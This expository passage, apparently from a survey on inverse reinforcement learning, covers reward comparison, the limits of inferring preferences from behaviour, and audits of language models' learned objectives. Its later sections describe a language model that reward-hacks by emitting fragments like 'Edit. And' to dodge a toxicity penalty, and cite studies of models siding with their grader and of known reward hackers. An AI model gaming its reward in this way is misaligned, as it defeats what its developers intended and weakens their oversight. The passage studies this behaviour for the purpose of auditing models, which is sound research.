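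These tests did not include STARC. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that calculating V(s) can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. But STARC needs V(s) for only one fixed policy and does not have to find the best one.

### Comparing a reward with human rankings

All these distances require a true reward, which rarely exists outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing inferred rewards with one another, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be right. But methods that share a mistaken assumption about behaviour may agree on a wrong result.

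Another option is to ask people to rank examples of behaviour and check whether the reward ranks them the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a number, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*:

(P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) )

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1.

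Suppose a car's reward is 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. As in the earlier self-driving example, this reward ranks a car that crashes on one trip in ten above a parked one. Most people would prefer the parked car but agree with the reward on the other five pairs among these four options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The formula weights every disagreement equally, even though this one determines whether an unsafe car should be on the road.

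Short clips can also mislead. Suppose someone who wants the cat in the kitchen ranks the four possible two-step walks from the hall by their kitchen reward. The arrivals reward gives the same order apart from one tie and scores 5/√30 = 0.91, because two steps are too few to reveal the pacing in and out. The shaped reward leads to perfect behaviour but scores only 0.67. It favours walks that end in the kitchen, because the clip stops before the cat is penalised for leaving. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping doesn't affect the coefficient when the behaviours being compared continue forever and start from the same distribution of states, so their proof doesn't cover clips that stop midway.

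The ranked examples need to be varied, or they will miss faults in situations they don't cover. In a small grid world about food and water, 12 varied examples gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners then chose between pairs of reward functions for that world. They picked the one that trained better agents 93% of the time when they could see the coefficient and 65% when they couldn't. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so the study did not test rankings with human errors.

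Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task with real human judgements, in which another 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the rewards of the six who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The researchers also developed a version of the coefficient that a computer can maximise directly, so people don't have to tune the weights themselves.

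Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used the coefficient to discard unpromising rewards for a racing game before training on them. This larger task required more comparisons, about 100, before the coefficient could predict comfortably better than chance which rewards would produce the preferred drivers. Their system collected at most 40 in each run, so the filter probably did little. An AI model made the comparisons by watching the races. It agreed with human judges 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 79% of the time.

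### Retraining on the inferred reward

The most common check is to train a new policy on the inferred reward and score it by the true one. This measures regret directly in the environment that matters, and it reveals errors in the inferred reward that training exploits. But it takes a lot of computation, and trying out the resulting policy may be dangerous in medicine or driving.

A good reward can get a poor score if training fails. Even a good score depends partly on how easy the reward is to learn from. In the bouncing-balls task of Wulfe and colleagues, policies trained on the true reward earned 9.6 and those trained on a shaped copy earned 12.0, both measured by the true reward, so retraining would make the copy seem better than the original.

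A wrong reward can also pass the test. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an inferred reward that ranks A first but C above B. The retrained agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it will go to C, the worst option. Moving a wall or making a floor slippery during the test can reveal some errors of this kind, but the tester has to think of the right change.

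It also matters that the policy used to test a learned reward is new. AIRL trains a policy alongside its reward, and in the maze those policies earned −5.4 and −5.1, about as much as an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the same two rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were reasonable only on the paths taken by the policies trained alongside them.

Gleave and colleagues built an extreme case of this, called Mirage. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, a false goal where the reward is higher than at the real one. On random behaviour its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, lower than that of any learned reward, and on expert behaviour it was practically zero. Agents trained on it earned −30.4, because optimisation led them to the false goal, which ordinary behaviour almost never reached. When the researchers mixed random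 and expert behaviour in the sample, some paths got round the wall and then wandered near the false goal, and the distance rose to 0.397. Retraining has the same limitation in principle, since Mirage would have scored well if the agent had never found the false goal.

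## When the assumed link between wants and actions is wrong

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows how a wrong behavioural model leads to a wrong reward, using the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. People tend to underestimate how long tasks take. An observer who allows only for random mistakes can't tell whether the student underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

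### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

An observer could try to avoid wrong assumptions by inferring the behavioural model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behavioural data makes this possible by itself. They call the behavioural model a *planner*, a rule p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. It includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward fit the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The argument has four steps:

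1. A person's behaviour comes from a planner and a reward, and the observer sees only the behaviour.
2. Every reward fits the behaviour when paired with some planner. For example, a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π fits with any reward.
3. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits, so a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out.
4. The pair that people would find reasonable is more complex, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

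Suppose someone can take an umbrella or leave it at home, and always leaves it. A reasonable explanation is that they would like to have it but forget. Armstrong and Mindermann's three *degenerate* pairs fit just as well:

| Planner | Reward for taking it | Reward for leaving it | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | 1 | 0 | Pack the umbrella |
| Indifferent: leaves it whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Anything |
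| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | Keep it out of the bag |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | Pack the umbrella |

The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. The anti-greedy pair describes a person who reliably does the opposite of what they want. Watching for longer doesn't show which pair is correct, because all four already predict the behaviour perfectly. Watching in other environments doesn't help either, because an observer can construct the same pairs from whatever the person does there.

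A helper who knows nothing about the planner can do little to limit the damage. If each reward can be anything from −1 to 1, either packing the umbrella or leaving it behind could make the person up to 2 worse off than the other choice would. Tossing a coin reduces the worst case to 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that no policy can guarantee regret below half the worst possible.

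### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). A program that contains a fitting planner and reward needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the person's policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines can turn a program for the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for instance, needs a reward that returns 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 otherwise. All three pairs are therefore close to the minimum length for a fitting pair.

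Similarly, if a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, so does −R with a planner that flips the sign of its reward before applying p. Flipping the sign adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its opposite.

These results depend on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the forgetful pair is a single character and the degenerate pairs are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a language in which operations such as flipping a sign or finding a maximum are short, as they are in ordinary languages. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

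The fourth step is only a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. The main argument for it is that a reasonable pair must record how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner would have to include such details. But even if the conjecture is false and the reasonable pair is as simple as any other, an observer who relies on simplicity has no reason to prefer it to its opposite.

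### What the replies concede

Most IRL methods avoid the problem by choosing the planner in advance. Assuming Boltzmann rationality excludes the indifferent pair, because a person with zero reward would then take the umbrella half the time. It also excludes the anti-greedy pair, because a Boltzmann-rational person is always more likely to choose a better option. It doesn't exclude rewards that restate the behaviour, so the observer has to restrict the reward too. This approach works, but the observer still can't infer the planner from the behaviour.

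Shah and colleagues looked for weaker assumptions. They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough, because someone who always maximises R behaves like someone who always minimises −R. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the reward in some tasks. For example, an observer can be fairly sure that tournament chess players want to win, and can use their blunders to learn how they plan. To apply this model of their planning to other tasks, the observer must assume that the players have the same biases there. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

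The observer could also examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and trust his confidence. These rewards are exact opposites, but a different program would produce the call in each case. The first would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The second would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below 50%. Reading the program would show which reward Alice has, provided that a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability. In a human brain, the observer would first have to work out which signals represent what.

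Alice could also tell the observer what she wants, but her statement would be another action, consistent with both an honest planner and one that says whatever will please the listener. People's accounts of their own values also change with details such as the order of the questions. It is often sensible to believe what people say, but doing so is another assumption about the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. They conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. In their view, people can't have learned these from observation alone. They propose finding a minimal set of these assumptions and building it into the method. This would bring the method's conclusions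 closer to human judgement, but human judgement doesn't settle every case. In a study of a puzzle about gambles, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

### Which errors a behavioural model tolerates

An observer must therefore assume a behavioural model, and any model simple enough to use will be at least slightly wrong. Whether this matters depends on whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, make the question precise. Let f be the model the observer assumes and g the one the person really follows. The observer sees the policy g(R) and infers some reward R′ for which f(R′) is the same policy. The assumed model f is *ε-robust*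 to g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R′) = g(R), the distance between R′ and R is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R′) = f(R), the distance is also at most ε, so the method works when the model is right.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce, so the observer never sees behaviour that the model rules out.
4. The two models differ for at least one reward.

STARC measures the distance between two rewards, scaled here so that 0 means they rank all policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. If rewards that produce the same behaviour under f always rank policies the same way, f is ε-robust to g only when a person who acts according to g behaves as f predicts for someone whose reward is within ε of that person's own.

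This condition is exact but hard to check. Earlier, Skalse and Abate (2023) gave simpler answers in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by asking when the inferred reward has exactly the same best policies as the true reward, or ranks all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Right best policies if the person | Right ranking of all policies if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Fits the model exactly and shows every optimal action | No guarantee |
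| Boltzmann-rational | Takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Fits the model at any noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Fits the model with any weight on entropy |

Boltzmann rationality is the most robust of the three assumptions. If a commuter is careless on Mondays and careful on other days, an observer who wrongly assumes a single noise level will still correctly infer the best policy, as long as the commuter's best action is always the most likely one. The observer may misjudge how bad the other actions are.

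None of the three models can guarantee that the observer will identify even the best policy if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected a small error of this kind to have only a small effect, but their later paper showed that the effect can be large in the worst case.

### How much a small error can cost

Even when a person's actual policy is always very close to the one the assumed model predicts, the observer can infer a reward that is far from the true one. Skalse and Abate proved that a model rules out this error only if rewards that are far apart always produce noticeably different policies. They also proved that no model meets this condition if a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy, so Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy both fail to meet it.

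For example, consider a Boltzmann-rational person with σ = 1. If taking an umbrella is worth 0.01 more than leaving it, they take it on 50.25% of mornings. If it is worth 0.01 less, they take it on 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. This matters little if the person is almost indifferent, but it matters more if they care a great deal and choose almost at random, perhaps because they can't tell which option is better. Excluding rewards close to zero doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward's numbers large while leaving the person almost no reason to prefer one policy to another.

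A wrong discount factor can also cause a large error, however close it is to the right one. Suppose a commuter can walk straight to the office for a reward of 1 or go through a café. The commuter plans with γ = 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. After seeing the commuter go straight to the office, the observer might infer a reward of 905 for entering the café and −1,000 for walking on from it. These rewards fit the behaviour if γ is 0.91, because the detour is then worth 905 − 910 = −5, but with the real γ the detour is worth 905 − 900 = 5, so a commuter with these rewards would take it.

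The right discount factor is hard to find because studies of how people discount future rewards give a fairly wide range of estimates. For some people, no constant factor fits. Shah and colleagues describe a common reversal in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later some of them take $100 immediately over $110 the next day. The first choice requires a daily discount factor above 100/110, or about 0.909, and the second requires one below it.

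Like the earlier results on new environments, these are worst-case results, because a single pair of rewards that the observer confuses is enough to break the guarantee. An observer who can rule out implausible rewards faces less risk. In the extreme case where only one transition has any reward, assuming the wrong discount factor does no harm, because the best policy no longer depends on the discount factor.

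### Experiments with wrong models

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they began with a negative result. They showed that when actions are continuous, for any recorded data there is a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. This demonstrator departs from the observer's assumptions only in the probabilities of the exact actions in the record, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

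They then looked for conditions that rule it out. If θ* is the list of numbers that define the true reward and θ the inferred list, they proved that

average of ‖θ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the real and assumed policies

The divergence is the KL divergence averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this requires that once a rising reward starts to make an action less attractive, raising the reward further never makes the action more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the assumption, so an observer can't simply assume it holds.

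They also proved that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. The bound can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it allows a divergence of about 11. By comparison, a policy that always picks the same action diverges by only 1.6 from one that picks at random. The bound guarantees that the divergence shrinks as the model improves, but it doesn't show that a discount factor error of 0.01 is harmless.

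In their experiments, the reward error did stay small when the model was nearly right. In three small grid worlds, the observer had to infer the value of a distant goal. A nearer waypoint had a reward of 1, patches of lava trapped the agent, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go wrong or cared too little about the future. The reward error grew steadily, with no sudden jumps, as their behaviour moved away from the assumed model.

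A third set of tests used a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, and the observer had to infer where the landing pad was. Hong and colleagues collected flights from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the researchers gradually mixed more of the imitation policy into a model of a near-perfect pilot.

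These experiments are consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorems because they allowed far fewer possible rewards. In each experiment the observer had to infer a single number, such as the pad's position, which ruled out potential shaping and the other changes that can make rewards with very different consequences fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that the distance between two lists of numbers is a poor measure of how differently two rewards rank policies. The experiments suggest that a nearly right model may be enough when the observer already knows most of the reward.

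### When more data make the answer worse

A systematic bias that the observer's model leaves out can mislead the observer more than a few random errors would. Suppose a short-sighted person can walk to a nearby cake worth 1 or to a distant cake. An observer thinks the distant cake is equally likely to be worth 4 or 0. The person never considers the distant cake, so choosing the nearby one is no evidence of the distant one's value. But an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with σ = 1 expects someone to choose the nearby cake only 5% of the time if the distant one is worth 4, and 73% of the time if it is worth 0. After one walk, the observer's probability that the distant cake is worth 4 falls from 50% to 6%. After two, it is below 1%. If the distant cake is in fact worth 4, each walk makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

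In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found this effect in simulations using 20 random environments, with 10 states and two actions, and 64 possible reward functions. The simulated people had biases including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated belief in their control over events. When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, the inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities.

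An approximate model of a person's bias was often enough to avoid misreading what the person wanted. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Observers also did better when they knew that a person was short-sighted but modelled this with the wrong formula, for example by treating a fixed planning horizon as a low discount factor.

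With the right model, an observer can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars. One who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same in most cases, but went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, so the observer could learn something about the short-sighted driver's reward.

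| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Similarity of inferred and true weights (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

By guessing among the four possible rewards, the observer would be right 25% of the time. In the 20 random environments, every type of bias except one modelled on loss aversion was also more informative than perfect rationality at some strength, given enough data. The observer in these comparisons knew the exact bias, which nobody knows about a real person. Chan and colleagues used only simulated people because they would have had no true reward to check against with real ones.

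Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They simulated people moving around a grid with good and bad squares, where moves sometimes didn't go as intended. Some of these people were overconfident or too cautious, some could see only nearby rewards, and some gave in to small temptations on the way to a larger reward. A neural network modelled the planner, taking a map and a reward and returning a policy. In one version, the researchers trained the network on tasks with known rewards, then kept it fixed and adjusted the reward in new tasks until its policy matched the person's. In the other, they knew no rewards and instead pushed the network towards optimal planning.

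Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated a planner, and its errors reduced accuracy much more than learning the bias improved it. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better overall. The study is from 2019, and better networks might change this result because the loss came from the network rather than from learning a bias.

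### Beliefs and preferences

Someone who leaves their umbrella at home may expect sun or may not mind getting wet. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a utility of −1 for them, getting wet has a utility of −w, and they believe it will rain with probability p. They leave the umbrella if p × w is below 1. One person thinks the chance of rain is 10% and would hate to get wet (w = 8). Another thinks the chance is 80% but hardly minds (w = 1). In both cases p × w is 0.8, so both leave the umbrella. Random variation in their choices doesn't distinguish them either, because under Boltzmann rationality the probability of taking the umbrella also depends only on p × w.

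A helper needs to tell these two people apart. If the real chance of rain is 80%, the person who hates getting wet loses 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 on average by leaving the umbrella behind and would lose only 1 by carrying it, so they would want a warning. The person who hardly minds is already making the right choice.

In structural estimation, economists try to infer a person's reward, beliefs and discount factor from their choices, as Rawat and Rust explain in their August 2026 survey. The umbrella example shows why choices alone can't determine all three. Economists usually assume rational expectations, so that the observer can estimate p from how often it actually rains and then infer w. If it rains on 80% of mornings, the observer concludes that anyone who leaves an umbrella at home has a w of at most 1.25. That is right for the person who hardly minds rain, but far too low for the person who hates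 it and underestimates the chance of it.

Skalse and Abate's theorems about wrong transition probabilities also apply to wrong beliefs, and they cover a difference in even one transition. In one of their examples, a person moves on a grid with a slippery floor. Someone who tries to move right ends up going straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Moves to the left get the same numbers with the signs reversed. Both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, so they produce the same behaviour on a slippery floor. On a dry floor there are no diagonal moves, and the rewards are opposites. If the person thinks the floor is slippery but the observer thinks the person knows it is dry, the observer can infer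 the opposite of what the person wants.

An observer can separate beliefs from preferences by changing one and not the other. Two people might leave their umbrellas at home, one because he doesn't mind getting wet and the other because she hates getting wet but thinks rain is unlikely. If both hear and believe a forecast of an 80% chance of rain, only she will start carrying her umbrella. The observer can also ask people how likely they think rain is, as researchers have done with language models. The first method assumes that people believe the forecast, and the second assumes that they act on the probability they report.

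### Feeds that treat engagement as preference

Social media companies rank posts by predicted likes, replies and viewing time. If they treat these predictions as a measure of what users value, they assume that people engage more with posts they value more. But people also reply to posts that make them angry.

Suppose a user replies to 6% of infuriating posts and 2% of friendly ones. Under Boltzmann rationality with σ = 1, the observer infers that the user values an infuriating post more by the difference in log-odds, log(6/94) − log(2/98), or about 1.1. Now suppose that anger adds 2 to the log-odds of replying without making the post any more valuable to the user. An observer who knew this would infer from the same reply rates that the user values the friendly post more, by about 0.9. The reply rates fit both explanations, so the observer can choose between them only by making an assumption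 about anger.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran a preregistered audit of Twitter, comparing the posts chosen by its engagement-based ranking with those in a feed that showed the newest posts first. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected. At least for political posts, engagement was a poor guide to what users said they valued.

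Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have shown users more posts that agreed with their existing views. The researchers therefore recommend balancing engagement with stated preferences. Stating a preference is also behaviour, and people may describe the feed they think they ought to want. Treating stated preferences as a better guide than replies to posts is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, though many users would probably accept it.

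A feed can also change the behaviour that the company uses to infer preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They suggest calling an action manipulative, or an *override* of someone's reward, when it puts the person in a situation where their own behaviour causes them high regret. A feed that shows an infuriating post to someone who can't resist replying would meet this definition if the person would much rather not have replied. But the company can't calculate that regret from the reply alone, because it first needs to know the person's reward.

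## Inferring the objectives of language models

An auditor can study a language model in ways that would be impossible with a person. They can ask it the same question thousands of times, compare it with a copy saved before its latest training, and change its beliefs. Recent studies use different methods of this kind to infer the objectives a model learned in training.

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) infers a single reward function that explains the difference between the text a model wrote before training and the text it wrote after. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of text to infer a probability distribution over reward functions. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) also uses the scores of the reward that trained the model, and describes that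 reward in plain language. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) gives two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what earns reward and compares how the copies behave.

| Study | What the auditor needs | What comes out | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Text from before and after training | One reward formula | Toxicity labels, retraining |
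| Bou and colleagues | Text from before and after training | A distribution over reward formulas | Toxicity classifier, retraining |
| Chen and colleagues | Copies saved throughout training, and the reward's score for any answer | A weighted list of objectives in words | Rewards with known parts, retraining, human judges |
| Højmark and colleagues | The ability to fine-tune the model | How far the model sides with its grader against someone else | Models trained to please a known party, known reward hackers |

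### One reward from two sets of text

Joselowitz and colleagues trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They used reinforcement learning, and the reward was minus the score of a toxicity classifier. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. They chose the training reward themselves so that they could check the recovered reward against it.

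Their method adapts maximum-margin IRL. A language model turns each text o into a list of numbers, h(o), and the inferred reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(o) = w·h(o) + b

The researchers pair a text o⁺ from the trained model with a text o⁻ from the earlier one. They adjust the weights w to increase the gap x = R(o⁺) − R(o⁻), using a loss of −x when the gap is positive and −2x when it is negative. A wrong ranking therefore raises the loss twice as much as a correct ranking with the same size gap lowers it.

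According to the paper's main text, the inferred rewards classified 84% of texts correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. An appendix gives lower figures for the 500 test sentences, half of which were toxic. The smaller model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of the harmless sentences but only 50% of the toxic ones, about 75% overall. The larger model's reward correctly classified 74.0% of the harmless sentences and 95.2% of the toxic ones, about 85% overall.

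The researchers also used the inferred rewards to train new copies of the models. For the smaller model, the rate of toxic continuations fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, slightly below the 6.7% achieved with the original reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% for the original reward. The match for the larger model is weak evidence, because the original reward had barely changed that model.

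The method fails when training has changed little. In one set of runs, the original training hardly reduced toxicity, so the two sets of text were nearly alike. The reward inferred for the smaller model then classified every test sentence as harmless. A copy of the model trained on that reward produced toxic continuations 16.5% of the time, more often than the model did before any of this training.

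The auditor therefore needs a copy of the model from before the training in question, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. Murthy and colleagues needed only closed models' answers to fit their three weights, because they took the three goals from an existing psychological theory. But weights fitted to a finished model reflect all of its training. When Murthy and colleagues followed open models through preference training, the choice of starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback data or the training algorithm did. Comparing texts from before and after the later training helps isolate what it changed.

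Joselowitz and colleagues also knew which objective they were looking for. In a small demonstration with sentences such as "The neighbour is pleasant", they used the trained model's non-toxic outputs as good examples and the earlier model's toxic outputs as bad ones. An auditor can sort outputs this way only after guessing that the training was about toxicity. The sorting was not designed to show whether the training had also made the model more flattering.

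Even in this simple setting, many rewards fitted the data. The researchers saved a reward after each of 60 passes of fitting. For the smaller model, eight of these rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text about equally well but gave very different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly gave high scores to harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, since each reward might represent a different human preference and a developer could choose among them.

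Some of the variety may be meaningless, however, because adding the same number to every reward changes neither the fit nor the training. For example, rewards of −8 for toxic text and 2 for harmless text are equivalent to rewards of 2 and 12, although the first pair looks like a penalty and the second like a bonus.

### A distribution over rewards

Bou and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier study, treat this ambiguity as something to measure. Their audit has three stages:

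1. Use Bayesian IRL to infer how plausible each set of reward weights is.
2. Add evidence in rounds, and check where the inferred reward is too uncertain to trust.
3. Train a copy of the original model on the inferred reward and compare it with one trained on the true reward.

In the first stage, each weight starts with a normal distribution centred on zero. The auditor then treats every pair of texts as a choice under the Bradley–Terry model:

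P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = logistic( α·θ·Δφ )

Here θ is the list of weights, Δφ is the difference between the two texts' features, and α is a constant that sets how consistent the choices are. The exact distribution over θ is hard to compute, so the researchers approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight. They use the mean of this approximation as the reward in the third stage.

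A toxicity classifier again supplied the true reward. The inferred reward ranked 75% of pairs correctly for a model with one billion parameters and 77% for one with eight billion. In a second test, with a reward for helpfulness, it ranked about 73% correctly for both models.

The researchers had split the pairs into five rounds, using the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. In the third stage, when they trained the one-billion-parameter model on the reward from round 1, it learned to *reward hack*, meaning that it scored well without doing what they wanted. Given an angry or obscene prompt, it often avoided toxic words by answering with fragments such as "Edit. And". The accuracy figures could easily hide this problem. Models trained on the rewards from rounds 2 to 5 wrote fluent, relevant text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did when training used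 the true reward.

Bou and colleagues attribute the failure to the many different rewards that still fitted the evidence after round 1. Suppose the features include rudeness and whether a sentence is complete. If almost every text in the first round is a complete sentence, Δφ for completeness is close to zero, and the pairs provide almost no information about its weight. The average weight stays near zero, so an unfinished sentence carries effectively no penalty. Reinforcement learning can then train the model to write fragments as an easy way to avoid being rude. A larger set of pairs is more likely to include some that differ in completeness. Mirage, the maze reward with a false goal, failed in a similar way, because ordinary behaviour rarely reached the place where the reward was wrong.

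The rewards from later rounds had the benefit of two to five times as many pairs, so the comparison mainly shows that more evidence helped. Bou and colleagues also emphasise that the distribution became narrower in every round, and they suggest that a widening would warn of conflicting evidence. But under their assumptions, the best-fitting variance vᵢ of each weight obeys

1/vᵢ (new) = 1/vᵢ (old) + α² · Σ (Δφᵢ)² · E[ p(1 − p) ]

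where the sum runs over the new pairs and p is the probability that the model assigns to the observed preference. The added term is never negative, so an exact fit can't widen the distribution, even if the new pairs contradict the old ones. Narrowing shows that the auditor has seen more pairs, and an auditor with the wrong behavioural model can become steadily more certain of a wrong reward.

Inferring the reward in five rounds instead of one increased certainty but did not improve the ranking of pairs. The logarithm of the distribution's volume fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. Because the model has 2,048 features, this is an average narrowing of only about 16% for each weight. The share of pairs ranked correctly was 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five. On single texts, the reward from five rounds was somewhat better at distinguishing toxic from harmless ones.

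The distribution is more useful for finding texts on which the reward is unreliable. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether they could detect the affected outputs. The variance of the inferred reward ranked an affected output above an unaffected one 86–88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and at most 58% for the toxicity classifier's score. The variance also correlated with a text's distance from the training data, at 0.989. Much of that correlation comes from the formula and would appear even if the inferred weights were wrong, because the variance of a linear reward is Σ vᵢφᵢ², which grows as the features move away from their average of zero.

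The linear reward can't represent a preference that depends on a combination of features, such as frankness being good in a review but bad in a condolence letter, unless the network already supplies a feature for that combination. The models had at most eight billion parameters and wrote only about 20 tokens per prompt in the toxicity experiments. Using a classifier as the ground truth made the checks possible, but a toxicity classifier doesn't measure whether a text makes sense. The researchers noticed the fragments in round 1 because they read the outputs as well as counting the toxic ones.

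### A reward described in words

Most readers would learn little about a model's objectives from a list of 2,048 weights, even a correct one. Chen and colleagues aim for a short list of objectives in ordinary language. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs copies of the model saved throughout training and the reward's score for each answer. It explains a reward that the auditor can already query, so it doesn't solve the inverse problem of finding a hidden reward from behaviour. It is useful to a developer who has trained a model on a reward network and doesn't know what that network rewards.

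The method approximates the reward r for an answer y to a prompt x by combining k simpler scores, for example as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) ≈ w₁·r₁(x, y) + … + w_k·r_k(x, y)

Each rᵢ is a number from 0 to 1 that a language model assigns using a description such as "increase response length and verbosity". Since nobody could try every possible description, Obj-Disco searches greedily, adding one objective at a time:

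1. Draw a random sample of prompts and keep those where the current list predicts the reward worst.
2. Show a language model how the answers to these prompts changed over training, along with the current list, and ask it to describe the trend.
3. From the descriptions it proposes, choose the one that most reduces the average squared error.
4. Add this objective to the list if other language models give similar scores from the same description, and if its average score follows a predictable curve over training.
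5. Repeat until the list contains k objectives.

Suppose the list so far contains only length, which predicts a score of 0.4 for a short answer about evading taxes. If the reward network gives that answer 0.7, the error of 0.3 makes the prompt a good candidate for the next round. The language model may then identify that the answers have become more likely to help with illegal acts, a change that length can't explain.

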